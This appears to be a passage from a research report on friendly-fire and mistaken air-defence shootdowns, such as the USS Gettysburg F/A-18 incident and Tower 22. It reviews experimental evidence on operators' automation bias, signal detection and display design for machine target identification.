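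The Navy released its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote it at length. The ship was tracking real aircraft, but the equipment that should have identified them as friendly was unreliable. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had failed for about three hours that evening and come back a little over two hours before the shots. The IFF equipment had been faulty for weeks. Crew members described stale displays, missing replies and failures of data association, in which the computer did not match replies to the track shared with other ships.

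A shift had changed while the jets were on their way back, and the new operators had not heard that the IFF equipment was failing, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets appeared on their screens as unknown, and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship then identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles of the kind the Houthis had fired at the group that night.

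It mattered that the operators did not know about the fault, because an operator who doesn't know will give a missing reply far too much weight, even if he reasons perfectly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working IFF system gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets and never from a missile. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely with a missile as with a jet, so it should raise a 10% suspicion that an object is a missile to about 85%. If the equipment misses half of all friendly replies, a missing reply is only twice as likely with a missile, and the suspicion should rise to about 18%.

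The *Gettysburg*'s crew had other ways to identify the aircraft, and The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" indicated they were friendly. The carrier's crew knew which of its jets were still in the air, but communication between the ships was poor, and some messages that evening went unanswered. The *Gettysburg*'s own radar was less useful than usual because the ship had reduced its coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar.

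The public accounts do not include how many seconds the captain had before he decided to fire, but they cover what happened afterwards in more detail. At 11:25 p.m., the strike group's legal adviser saw friendly symbols where the display had shown a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26, so a prompt order could at best have prevented the second.

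The investigators held the captain responsible. They judged his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given everything he could have known, and found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from poor equipment and limited practice. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

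*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the accident to too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, so someone who read only this summary would think the failure was entirely human. A naval officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board" and that the Navy had since worked to fix the software. More than thirty American warships had taken part in the campaign, yet only the *Gettysburg* is known to have shot down a friendly jet. The IFF fault therefore made the accident more likely, but the shift change, the false belief about the landings and the poor communication are also needed to explain it.

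### Two disputed or incomplete accounts

Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was approaching Grozny in southern Russia on 25 December 2024 when explosions damaged it. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025), Kazakh investigators found damage typical of a missile strike but stressed that their findings were preliminary.

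Russia has since accepted that its air defences caused the damage. The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner shot down* reports that in October 2025 President Putin attributed the damage to a Ukrainian drone in the area and a technical malfunction, and said that two missiles had exploded several metres from the aircraft. In a joint statement in April 2026, Russia and Azerbaijan blamed the "unintended activation" of an air defence system.

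These explanations place the failure at different steps. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* reports that, in Putin's version, the crew fired the missiles at drones, so a person or system chose a target before the malfunction. If the activation was unintended, there may have been no decision to fire, but an unintended activation could also include a person pressing the wrong button.

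The evidence that the system was a Pantsir-S1, the short-range Russian vehicle described earlier, is weaker than the evidence for a Russian missile. JAMnews names the Pantsir in its own summary, and *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, attributes the same identification to preliminary findings. The joint statement, as the press reported it, does not name the system. No public account establishes what the crew saw, what label the track carried, which mode the system was in or how much time anyone had to decide. Kazakhstan's transport ministry said after the joint statement that its investigation was continuing, according to Caucasian Knot.

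In Denmark, the dispute is about what soldiers fired at. On 28 September 2025, during a wave of drone reports, soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 shots at an object they took for a drone. The military first said the shooting happened at 8:20 p.m., about ten minutes after a Norwegian passenger plane had passed over. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) cites evidence from the Danish broadcaster TV2 against this timeline. The plane passed over between 8:06 and 8:07, and at 8:09 a resident sent a message that soldiers had just shot at a plane.

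The ten-minute gap had been the best evidence that the plane and the target were different objects. On 1 October 2026, the military withdrew the time it had given for the shots. It now accepts that they were fired earlier, possibly as the plane passed, as Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe sobre incursiones* reports. It still thinks the target was probably a drone, and the soldiers insist that they did not fire at a plane, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026).

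The soldiers estimated by eye that the object was at a height of 150 to 200 metres, while the plane flew at 2,800 metres. They could have mistaken the plane for something smaller and lower, because a plane of this type, with a wingspan of about 28 metres, looks as wide from directly below as an object 1.5 to 2 metres across at the height they reported. This does not show that they did. The published accounts describe no radar or camera handoff to the soldiers, so the case offers little evidence about automation. The soldiers could have learned from flight-tracking data that a plane was overhead, if someone had passed it on in time.

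### A missed attack and a held shot

A crew can also fail to engage a hostile aircraft. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than seventy people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The next day, officials told reporters that the base had probably mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time (Martinez, Flaherty and Kingston, 2024, *Enemy drone that hit US base in Jordan possibly confused with American*). Soon afterwards, The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* reported a defence official's different explanation, that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected.

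The later army investigation supports neither version. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported on the parts that the army had released. At 5:31 a.m., the system alerted the night crew to an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew and its camera were following the American drone as it landed. Nobody assessed the unknown object, so its track stayed "unknown", and the attack drone struck about four minutes later. The investigators found no wrong "friendly" label.

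The crew members, however, said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or considered too distant to matter. Their radar did not indicate whether an object was a drone. The base had electronic defences but no weapon that could shoot a drone down, because four months earlier commanders had refused its request for one. The crew could still have ordered everyone to take cover. A false alarm would only have interrupted people's sleep, so the crew needed much weaker evidence to give that order than to fire. About ninety minutes earlier, the crew had received an intelligence report that local militias were discussing an attack.

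On 20 November 2026, a Swedish pilot over Poland decided not to fire at an object that radar and Ukrainian tracking data indicated was a Russian cruise missile. NATO's air operations centre had given him a "condition-based order", which Fakti.bg's *Swedish Gripen pilot had permission to shoot down missile over Poland* explains as permission to decide for himself once certain conditions were met. One condition was identification, but the weather prevented him from identifying the object by eye or with his Gripen fighter's cameras, according to the Polish general quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland*.

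The Gripen is a fighter, not a short-range ground system, and NATO was still investigating when these reports appeared. But the pilot was in a similar position to a gunner whose camera shows nothing useful. Others had given him a track and a probable identity, neither of which he could check with his own sensors. Two missiles and a suspected drone fell in Poland that day without injuring anyone. Whether the impacts hurt people does not prove his decision right or wrong. He followed the rule he had received, and the commanders who wrote it are responsible for deciding whether it required too much evidence.

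### The cases compared

A dash in the table means that the accounts cited above do not establish the point.

| Case and type of system | Sensor data | Label | What could have contradicted it | Time | Step that failed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS752, short-range | Real track, about 105° out | Threat | Climb, speed, camera, command | Under about 3 minutes | Registration, identification, approval | Official Iranian, disputed by Canada |
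| Tornado, area defence | Real track, no IFF reply | Anti-radar missile | Information on friendly flights | — | Machine classification | Partial, from an insider |
| F-18, area defence | False track | Ballistic missile | A second radar | — | Detection, meaning of an order | Partial; blame disputed |
| *Gettysburg*, area defence | Real tracks, faulty IFF | Unknown, then cruise missile | The carrier's list of jets in the air | Almost 5 minutes without a cease-fire order | Identification, communication | Official, partly redacted |
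| Flight 8243, probably short-range | — | — | — | — | — | Partial; investigation unfinished |
| Borris, soldiers' gunfire | A sighting; a plane on flight tracking | Drone | Flight-tracking data | — | Possibly identification | Official, revised and disputed |
| Tower 22, short-range electronic defences | Unknown object on radar | Unknown | Camera, intelligence warning | About 4 minutes | Assessment, warning | Official, heavily redacted |
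| Gripen, fighter | Track and launch information | Suspected cruise missile | A clear view of the object | — | None known | Official, preliminary |

### Did the operators trust the machine too much?

The operator's trust in the machine is a useful explanation for a mistaken shooting only if the machine gave a wrong answer, the operator had the time and means to check it, and trust kept the operator from checking. Operators rely on equipment in every engagement, including the correct ones, so reliance alone does not explain a mistake.

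The Tornado shooting comes closest to this description. The software mislabelled the aircraft, and the army had taught its crews to accept such labels, but it is unclear what the firing crew could have checked in the time it had.

The F-18 shootdown fits this pattern less well. The crew accepted a false track, but commanders had put the launchers on standby because they no longer fully trusted automatic mode. That safeguard failed because the tactical director misunderstood what his order would do. Less trust in the label might have helped, but requiring a separate command to fire would also have helped, whatever anyone believed about the track.

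On the *Gettysburg*, the screens showed "unknown" at first, so the operators did not simply repeat a hostile label from the machine. They mistakenly trusted that the IFF equipment worked, and colleagues who knew of the fault had not told them. Telling operators to be more sceptical is a weak remedy, because doubting every device equally would not help them identify the broken one.

At Tower 22, the crew paid too little attention to the machine. The radar detected an object in time, and people looked elsewhere.

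Bad data played a part in the PS752 and *Gettysburg* shootings and in both Patriot accidents. Bad data and misplaced trust can both explain the same shooting, since wrong data usually leads to a shot only if nobody catches it. On the *Gettysburg*, other people had information that could have corrected what was on the screen. In the PS752 shooting, the radar misalignment did not affect the readings of the aircraft's climb and speed.

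Lost communications mattered in both the PS752 and *Gettysburg* shootings. The Iranian operator knew that he had not reached his command and, by Iran's account, had to hold fire without approval. The *Gettysburg*'s crew did not know what they were missing. A rule against firing when a link is lost might have saved PS752, but it would not have helped the *Gettysburg*'s crew, who believed their links were working. Such a rule would also stop a crew that has lost its link from firing at real missiles.

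There is little evidence on fatigue. Only the Tower 22 investigators clearly identify it, citing "cumulative exhaustion". The army afterwards cut night shifts from twelve hours to eight. The crew that shot down PS752 had reached its position around midnight and fired soon after six in the morning, so tiredness is plausible, but Iran published nothing about the crew's rest that could confirm it or rule it out.

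The evidence for command pressure is stronger, though the pressure took different forms. Patriot crews worked in a climate that rewarded trust in the system. The crew at Tower 22, led by a sergeant or other enlisted leader, did not feel "fully empowered" to make important decisions. The captain of the *Gettysburg* had been surprised by a change of plan that gave more jets an air defence role, and had called his superiors to object. By contrast, commanders had told the Gripen pilot in advance what he had to know before firing, and this rule gave him a reason to hold back as well as permission to fire.

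Misplaced trust partly explains the Tornado shootdown but does not explain mistaken shootings well in general. In the other well-documented cases, someone lacked information that was available from another person or sensor, or gave an order without understanding what the system would do in response. More scepticism from the operator could have helped in some of these cases, but only if the operator had also had someone to ask and time to get an answer.

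### Why accidents cannot give an error rate

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven Patriot engagements in 2003, or 18%. The eleven all came from one war, one type of system and one set of rules, so they are not a random sample of all possible engagements. Even if they were, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

The figure also measures only how often a shot was wrong. A pilot would rather know how often a friendly aircraft gets shot at, which requires the number of friendly flights that the crews tracked but did not fire on. If there were hypothetically 1,000 such flights, the two accidents would mean a risk of about 0.2% per flight, and if there were 20,000, the risk would be about 0.01%. The accident reports do not include the real total.

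Investigated accidents are also a selected sample. Armies investigate a destroyed jet thoroughly, but a wrong track that an operator quickly corrects may leave no public record. Hawley mentions reports of close calls during the 1991 war and similar incidents in later tests, but gives no count of either. Accident files also normally omit engagements in which a crew correctly accepted the machine's label.

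This makes it hard to prove even that a suspected cause raises the risk. Suppose nine out of ten crews accept the machine's label without checking it, and checking makes no difference to how often crews shoot the wrong aircraft. Investigators would still find an unchecked label in about nine out of ten mistaken shootings, and it would look like the cause. To learn whether checking helps, researchers have to compare crews that check with crews that do not, and count correct decisions as well as mistakes.

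## What do experiments show about people acting on a machine's identification?

Experiments allow a comparison that accident files do not, because the experimenters decide when the machine is wrong. But a limited search found no experiment in which people received a radar track, watched a camera turn to it and then decided whether a weapon should fire. Doroftei and colleagues based their recommendations on trials with real counter-drone equipment, but those trials produced lessons for designers and did not compare operators with and without a machine's identification. The controlled experiments each test one or two steps in the chain from radar track to firing decision, mostly on students or members of the public.

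*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) uses the most realistic on-screen information of these studies. In its first experiment, 28 participants judged threats in a simulated combat control system. Clicking on an object showed its speed, altitude, origin, electronic emissions and identification response. The researchers measured how often participants recognised threats and raised false alarms under different workloads. They discarded the data of ten participants who had completed less than 55% of their tasks. This makes the remaining data cleaner but excludes the people who fell behind, whose results matter most for a crew facing many aircraft at once.

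People who rely on a machine's identification make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they miss something because the machine gave no alert. Psychologists count both as automation bias. Rejecting advice that they had good reason to accept is usually called algorithm aversion. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who review alerts about attacks on drones' own systems, gives the example of a pilot who disregards a valid jamming alert and loses the drone. A remedy for one of these errors can make another more common, so it matters which one an experiment measured.

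### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then suggested an identification, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

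People who were least familiar with AI changed their answer after an estimated 19% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 29% for those with moderate familiarity and 22% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was right. Participants had also averaged only 53% in practice, where guessing would give 50%, so many of them had good reason to accept help. Few people were at the top of the familiarity scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

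Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. For the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, their model predicts that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of the cadets would change to the wrong answer when the advice was wrong. Both figures understate how often people gave up a right answer, because they include people who had started with the wrong answer and so had nothing to change.

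The cadets' training is one possible reason for the gap. They had also scored better in practice, 77% against the public's 52%, but practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice. The two groups differed in other ways that the model could not fully account for. For example, all the cadets attended one American academy, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar.

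Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure probably doesn't measure aversion. The number of trials they counted matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the participant already agreed with the AI. The advice was right in only about half of these rounds, so 45% of the total means that people kept their answer in about nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Many of them must already have had the right answer.

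If the advice was right exactly half the time, the same counts suggest that the public changed about 80 wrong answers to right ones and 143 right answers to wrong ones, so the AI made them less accurate. On the same assumption, the cadets changed about 30 wrong answers to right ones and 20 right answers to wrong ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so the cadets gained nothing from it. The result shows that they believed what the researchers told them about the adviser, which is sensible only if such statements are true.

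The conditions in these experiments differed from those at an air defence console. The participants had a single picture, no radar track and no colleague to ask, and nobody fired a weapon. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an operator usually sees the label first. A label may influence where people look before they form an opinion. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment with fingerprint examiners, whose computer normally lists possible matches from most to least similar. The researchers shuffled the list without telling the examiners, who still spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

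Neither aircraft experiment measured errors of omission. Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the researchers could not tell whether the absence of advice made anyone less alert. This kind of test cannot reproduce the mistake made by the crew at Tower 22, who never assessed an unknown track.

### When people cannot check the answer

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues showed participants eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to launch a simulated missile.

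In two experiments, a robot told participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with their identification, they reversed it 58.3% of the time in the laboratory experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67.3% of the time in the online one, which had 423. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were right, compared with 53.8% of final answers when the robot had disagreed. Online, the figures were 65.0% and 41.3%.

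These rates are far higher than the cadets' 8.3%, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement. It probably also matters that the cadets could look at the wings again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. The researchers stress that they did not try to model real military procedures, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a gunner with a clear camera picture would defer to the machine, though they are more relevant to a gunner looking at a few blurred pixels.

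People deferred to the machine mostly when they were unsure. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer after the machine disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. Participants were also less willing to change a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, which seems to have made them more cautious.

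People do not defer to a machine in every realistic-looking task. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that put participants through battlefield simulations involving moral decisions and recorded what they did. The project found that people working with an AI decision aid did not necessarily give its data any weight. Moral choices differ from identifying an aircraft, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will follow every machine in every military setting.

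### Telling targets apart and being willing to say "hostile"

An operator who shoots down more attackers after the arrival of a new system may have become better at recognising them, or may simply have become readier to call things hostile. **Signal detection theory** separates the two. It uses the hit rate, the share of hostile objects that the operator calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate, the share of other objects that the operator calls hostile:

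ability to discriminate: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

willingness to say "hostile": c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An operator with a higher d′ separates the two kinds of object better, and one with a lower c needs less evidence before saying "hostile".

Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 judges 100 objects, of which 10 are hostile. The table shows what happens if only the operator's willingness changes.

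| Willingness to say "hostile" | c | Hostile objects recognised, of 10 | Other objects called hostile, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 0 | 8.4 | 14.3 |
| High | −0.5 | 9.3 | 27.8 |

If a machine's labels move the operator from the middle row to the bottom one, the operator recognises about one more attacker but also calls 13 or 14 more harmless objects hostile. Someone who counted only the attackers recognised would see an improvement, although the operator is no better at telling attackers from harmless objects.

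Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) observed a shift of this kind in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. Seventy young adults at a Canadian university searched sonar images for mines, and in some blocks a recognition aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers used two settings for the aid, both correct in 83% of images but with different balances of false alarms and misses. One setting gave false alarms in 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. The other gave false alarms in 24% and missed 10%.

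Participants who did not know that the aid's setting had changed became more willing to report a mine when the aid reported mines more often. Their average response criterion, c, fell slightly, from 1.12 to 1.01 (a lower value means more willingness to report), but their ability to discriminate did not improve significantly. Participants who knew the false-alarm rate were almost equally willing to report a mine in both settings, but they were no better at discriminating either. The equivalent in air defence would be a crew that calls more aircraft hostile because an engineer has adjusted the software, even though nobody told the crew to be more aggressive.

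A machine's labels are useful evidence if the machine is right more often than chance and makes different mistakes from the operator. The operator will then make fewer mistakes overall by requiring less proof before judging a target hostile when the label is "hostile", and more when it is "friendly". After practice, participants in the mine experiment were right in 84% of images without the aid. If their errors had been independent of the aid's, the best way of combining their judgements with its labels would have been right about 90% of the time. But with the aid, they were right in 81% or 82% of images.

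The person and the machine together did no better than either did alone. Their judgments could not be expected to be independent, since both used the same sonar image, and participants may have tired because the blocks with the aid were twice as long. Even so, the result is disappointing, given that the machine was about as good as the person.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that, like IFF, could confirm a soldier was friendly if his transponder replied but otherwise could only label him "unknown". Twenty-four people used it in a simulated combat task while the researchers varied its reliability. Participants who knew the reliability adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately than those who did not. The study involved soldiers on foot rather than aircraft, but the reasoning about a missing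 reply is the same as on the *Gettysburg*.

How well people catch a machine's errors also depends on which errors it makes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) applies signal detection theory to people who check matches proposed by face-recognition software. Its main finding, given in its full title, is that detection depends on the algorithm and its security configuration. A figure for how many errors operators catch with one air defence system may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same system after an update.

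### Does automating the choice do more harm than automating the information?

Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, described in the first section, distinguish software that gathers and analyses information from software that chooses an action. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared the two in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen participants decided which friendly units should attack which enemy targets. In some conditions the computer only supplied information about the units, and in others it recommended pairings, with three degrees of help.

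When the automation worked, people decided faster than they did by hand. When the more reliable version failed, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When the less reliable version failed, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises what appears to be the same experiment and adds that participants trusted the recommendations more but found that working from information took more mental effort. That effort may protect them, because people who have to compare the units themselves can notice an odd figure that they would have less reason to look at if they were given a finished choice.

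This experiment had only eighteen participants and used an artillery-like task, so it could not settle the question for other kinds of work. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined eighteen experiments from different fields. More automation generally improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also left people with a poorer understanding of the situation and made their performance worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

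Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged this conclusion in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. This may be because trained crews with many instruments have other ways to notice a failure. It may also be because realistic simulations use few crews and vary in many ways at once, so a real effect could go undetected. Air defence crews resemble the nuclear operators in their training and the laboratory participants in their lack of time, so neither set of findings fully applies to them.

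Automating the choice therefore probably does more harm than supplying only information when the software fails, but the total harm also depends on how often it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operators who receive recommendations make wrong decisions in 1% of cases when the software works and 60% when it fails. Operators who receive only information make wrong decisions in 3% and 30%. If the software fails in 1% of cases, operators with recommendations make wrong decisions about 1.6% of the time, and those with only information about 3.3%. If it fails in 10% of cases, the figures are 6.9% and 5.7%. The two are equal at a failure rate of about 6%. A commander who cannot estimate the failure rate, perhaps because the enemy has changed its aircraft or tactics, has a good reason to prefer information.

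The boundary between providing information and choosing an action is harder to find in air defence than in these experiments. Software that labels an object "hostile" provides information about it, but if the rules let a crew fire at anything hostile, the label almost determines the action as well. The Patriot software's label for the Tornado had this effect. A camera picture leaves the operator much more to judge.

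### Time, workload and fatigue

The aircraft experiments used 7- and 10-second limits, but they don't isolate the effect of time pressure. After AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answer about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The harder rounds gave them less time and also hid an identifying feature completely, so either could explain the difference. In air defence the two often occur together, since a fast target leaves little time to wait for a better view. An experiment would have to vary them separately to show whether extra seconds help when the picture stays bad.

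In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of a related military task, participants searched for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. At times of day when they were alert, the cues did not improve their detection or classification. Tiredness did not worsen detection with the cues, but it made participants more confident in their false alarms. A commander who asks a tired operator "are you sure?" may therefore get a confident answer that is less reliable than usual.

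### Rare errors and experienced operators

More accurate machines can leave people less prepared for mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Training only partly solves this, because operators may never see a mistake while practising. If a system mislabels one track in 500 and an operator practises on 200 tracks, there is a 67% chance that every label will be right.

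The type of error also affects how people respond. Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore genuine alerts, while a machine that seldom gives an alert may lead them to assume that no alert means no threat. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) varied both the reliability of an aid and its type of error while people searched images for enemy targets. It concluded that explaining their behaviour required a theory with more than one process. An operator's answer to a single question such as "how much do you trust the system?" may therefore poorly predict whether they would challenge a hostile label or search for a target the system had missed.

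Experience helps with the task but does not reliably protect people from the machine's errors. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested professional controllers on detecting aircraft on conflicting courses. With reliable automation, they detected conflicts better and sooner than by hand. With imperfect automation, their performance got significantly worse. They also felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect, so they had noticed its weakness, but their performance still fell. Controllers are closer to an air defence crew than the students in most other studies because they track aircraft on radar under time pressure, although their aim is to keep aircraft apart and they have no weapon.

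Responsibility for the result may make people check more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a study of hiring software, reviews earlier flight-simulator experiments. In one, participants showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But an air defence operator is also responsible for stopping attacks in time, and one who fears blame for a missed missile may become less willing to question a hostile label.

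In another of these experiments, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two people who read the same label on the same display may each assume that the other has checked it. A second operator is more likely to catch an error if they have different information, such as a visual sighting or a list of friendly flights.

### When is it reasonable to follow the machine?

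Critics of the idea of automation bias can argue that people should follow a machine that is usually more accurate than they are. Suppose that a machine identifies 95% of objects correctly and an operator 80%, that their mistakes are independent, and that half the objects are hostile. On average, they will disagree on 23 of every 100 objects, and the machine will be correct on 19 of those and the operator on 4. If the operator always follows the machine, the average number of mistakes per 100 objects falls from 20 to 5.

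In four of those five mistakes, the operator had the right answer and abandoned it because the computer disagreed. The operator was following the best simple rule available, but an investigator who looked only at these cases might call it bias. The percentage of wrong recommendations that people follow is therefore not enough by itself to show that they rely on a machine too much.

The reply is sound but incomplete, because a machine that is better on average can still be more likely than the operator to be wrong in a particular disagreement. Suppose that only 10% of objects are hostile, and that the machine labels an object "hostile" but the operator thinks it is not. The odds that the object is hostile are 1 to 9 before either judgement. The machine's label is 19 times as likely for a hostile object as for any other, and the operator's "no" is a quarter as likely for a hostile object as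 for any other. Together they change the odds to 4.75 to 9, a probability of about 35%. The operator would be right to resist the label, even though the machine makes far fewer mistakes overall.

The decision to fire also depends on the consequences of a mistake. In the first example, where half the objects are hostile, an object that the machine calls hostile and the operator does not has an 83% probability of being hostile. If the commander considers a wrong shot nine times as bad as a missed attacker, the crew should fire only if that probability is above 90%. The crew can therefore reasonably believe the machine and still hold fire while looking for more evidence.

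Few people do this arithmetic. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, they tend to average their own judgement and the machine's. If an operator puts the probability that an object is hostile at 20% and the machine puts it at 90%, the average is 55%. The correct answer is about 69% if both started from even odds and used independent evidence, but still 20% if the machine has no evidence of its own. Averaging is tolerable for someone who knows nothing about the source, but it gives too little weight to good independent evidence and too much to a label the machine is only repeating.

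Experiments differ in how well they separate reasonable reliance from bias. Holbrook's participants rated the robot's competence at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, so most of them believed they were deferring to a better judge. They received no feedback that could have corrected this belief. The robot disagreed with them in six of the twelve trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree at least that often with about 16% of participants as accurate as those in the laboratory, so the disagreements did not by themselves show that the robot was unreliable. The participants' behaviour shows a strong readiness to trust an unproven machine, but it does not show that they ignored evidence of its failure.

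Kahn and colleagues' easier rounds are better evidence that participants checked too little, because the answer was visible in the picture. Still, a participant who had read that the AI was extensively tested might reasonably have doubted what they saw after looking for a few seconds. The mine experiment compared results, so it doesn't depend on knowing people's motives. If people perform no better with an aid than without it, they are using it badly, whether they trust it too much or too little.

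A fairer test for air defence would vary the machine's accuracy and the quality of the camera picture separately. Operators who rely on the machine for good reasons should follow it more when it is more accurate and less when the picture is clear and contradicts it. Operators with automation bias would change little in either case. The experimenters would also have to record whether participants opened the picture when they had time to.

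## Which changes to displays, automation and training improve operators' decisions?

The simplest remedy for a doubtful label is to show the operator the evidence for it. A limited search found no experiment that tested such displays on air defence crews, so the case for them relies on reasoning, related experiments and what went wrong in accidents.

### Sources, ages, confidence and the raw image

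If the display shows the source and age of each part of a track, as the SAPIENT records described earlier would allow, the operator may notice that two apparent confirmations came from the same radar.

The extra lines take time to read. If they take two seconds per track, an operator with six drones and 45 seconds spends 12 seconds reading them, which is longer than a proper camera check takes. Designers can reduce the reading time by showing the details only for the selected track and marking old labels on the main picture. But operators in a hurry may then never open the details.

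A confidence figure is quicker to read but easier to misunderstand. A figure of 92% is well calibrated if about 92 of every 100 tracks that receive it turn out to be hostile. Engineers might confirm this calibration with recordings in which half the tracks are hostile. If a crew uses the software where one track in ten is hostile, the same evidence supports a probability of about 56%, and where one in a hundred is hostile, about 10%. The software therefore has to adjust its figure to the local proportion of hostile tracks, which may not be well known.

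Participants in the mine experiment were no better at recognising mines when they knew the aid's false-alarm rate. Reliability figures can help an operator decide how much evidence to require, but the operator still needs a source for that evidence.

The raw image is one such source. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how crews could supervise uncrewed naval boats, proposes a display that keeps unfiltered data available beside the software's interpretation and the reasons for it. Two naval experts judged the design, after two others had judged earlier versions, but none of these evaluations measured whether the display helped anyone identify more objects correctly. An image of only a few warm pixels can also mislead if the word "hostile" appears next to it, because the operator may see what the label suggests.

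### Asking for the operator's judgement first

One way to prevent this is to let the operator identify the object before the computer's answer appears. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe a system in which the operator and the computer each identify every track, and the computer stores the two answers separately. At the lowest level of help, the operator sees the computer's answer only on request. At the next level, the computer compares the answers and alerts the operator to any disagreement.

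In the earlier example, a machine that was right 95% of the time and an operator who was right 80% of the time disagreed on 23 of every 100 tracks. Alerts on those tracks would flag four of the machine's five mistakes. But checking all 23 at ten seconds each would take almost four minutes, which a crew has in a quiet hour but not during an attack.

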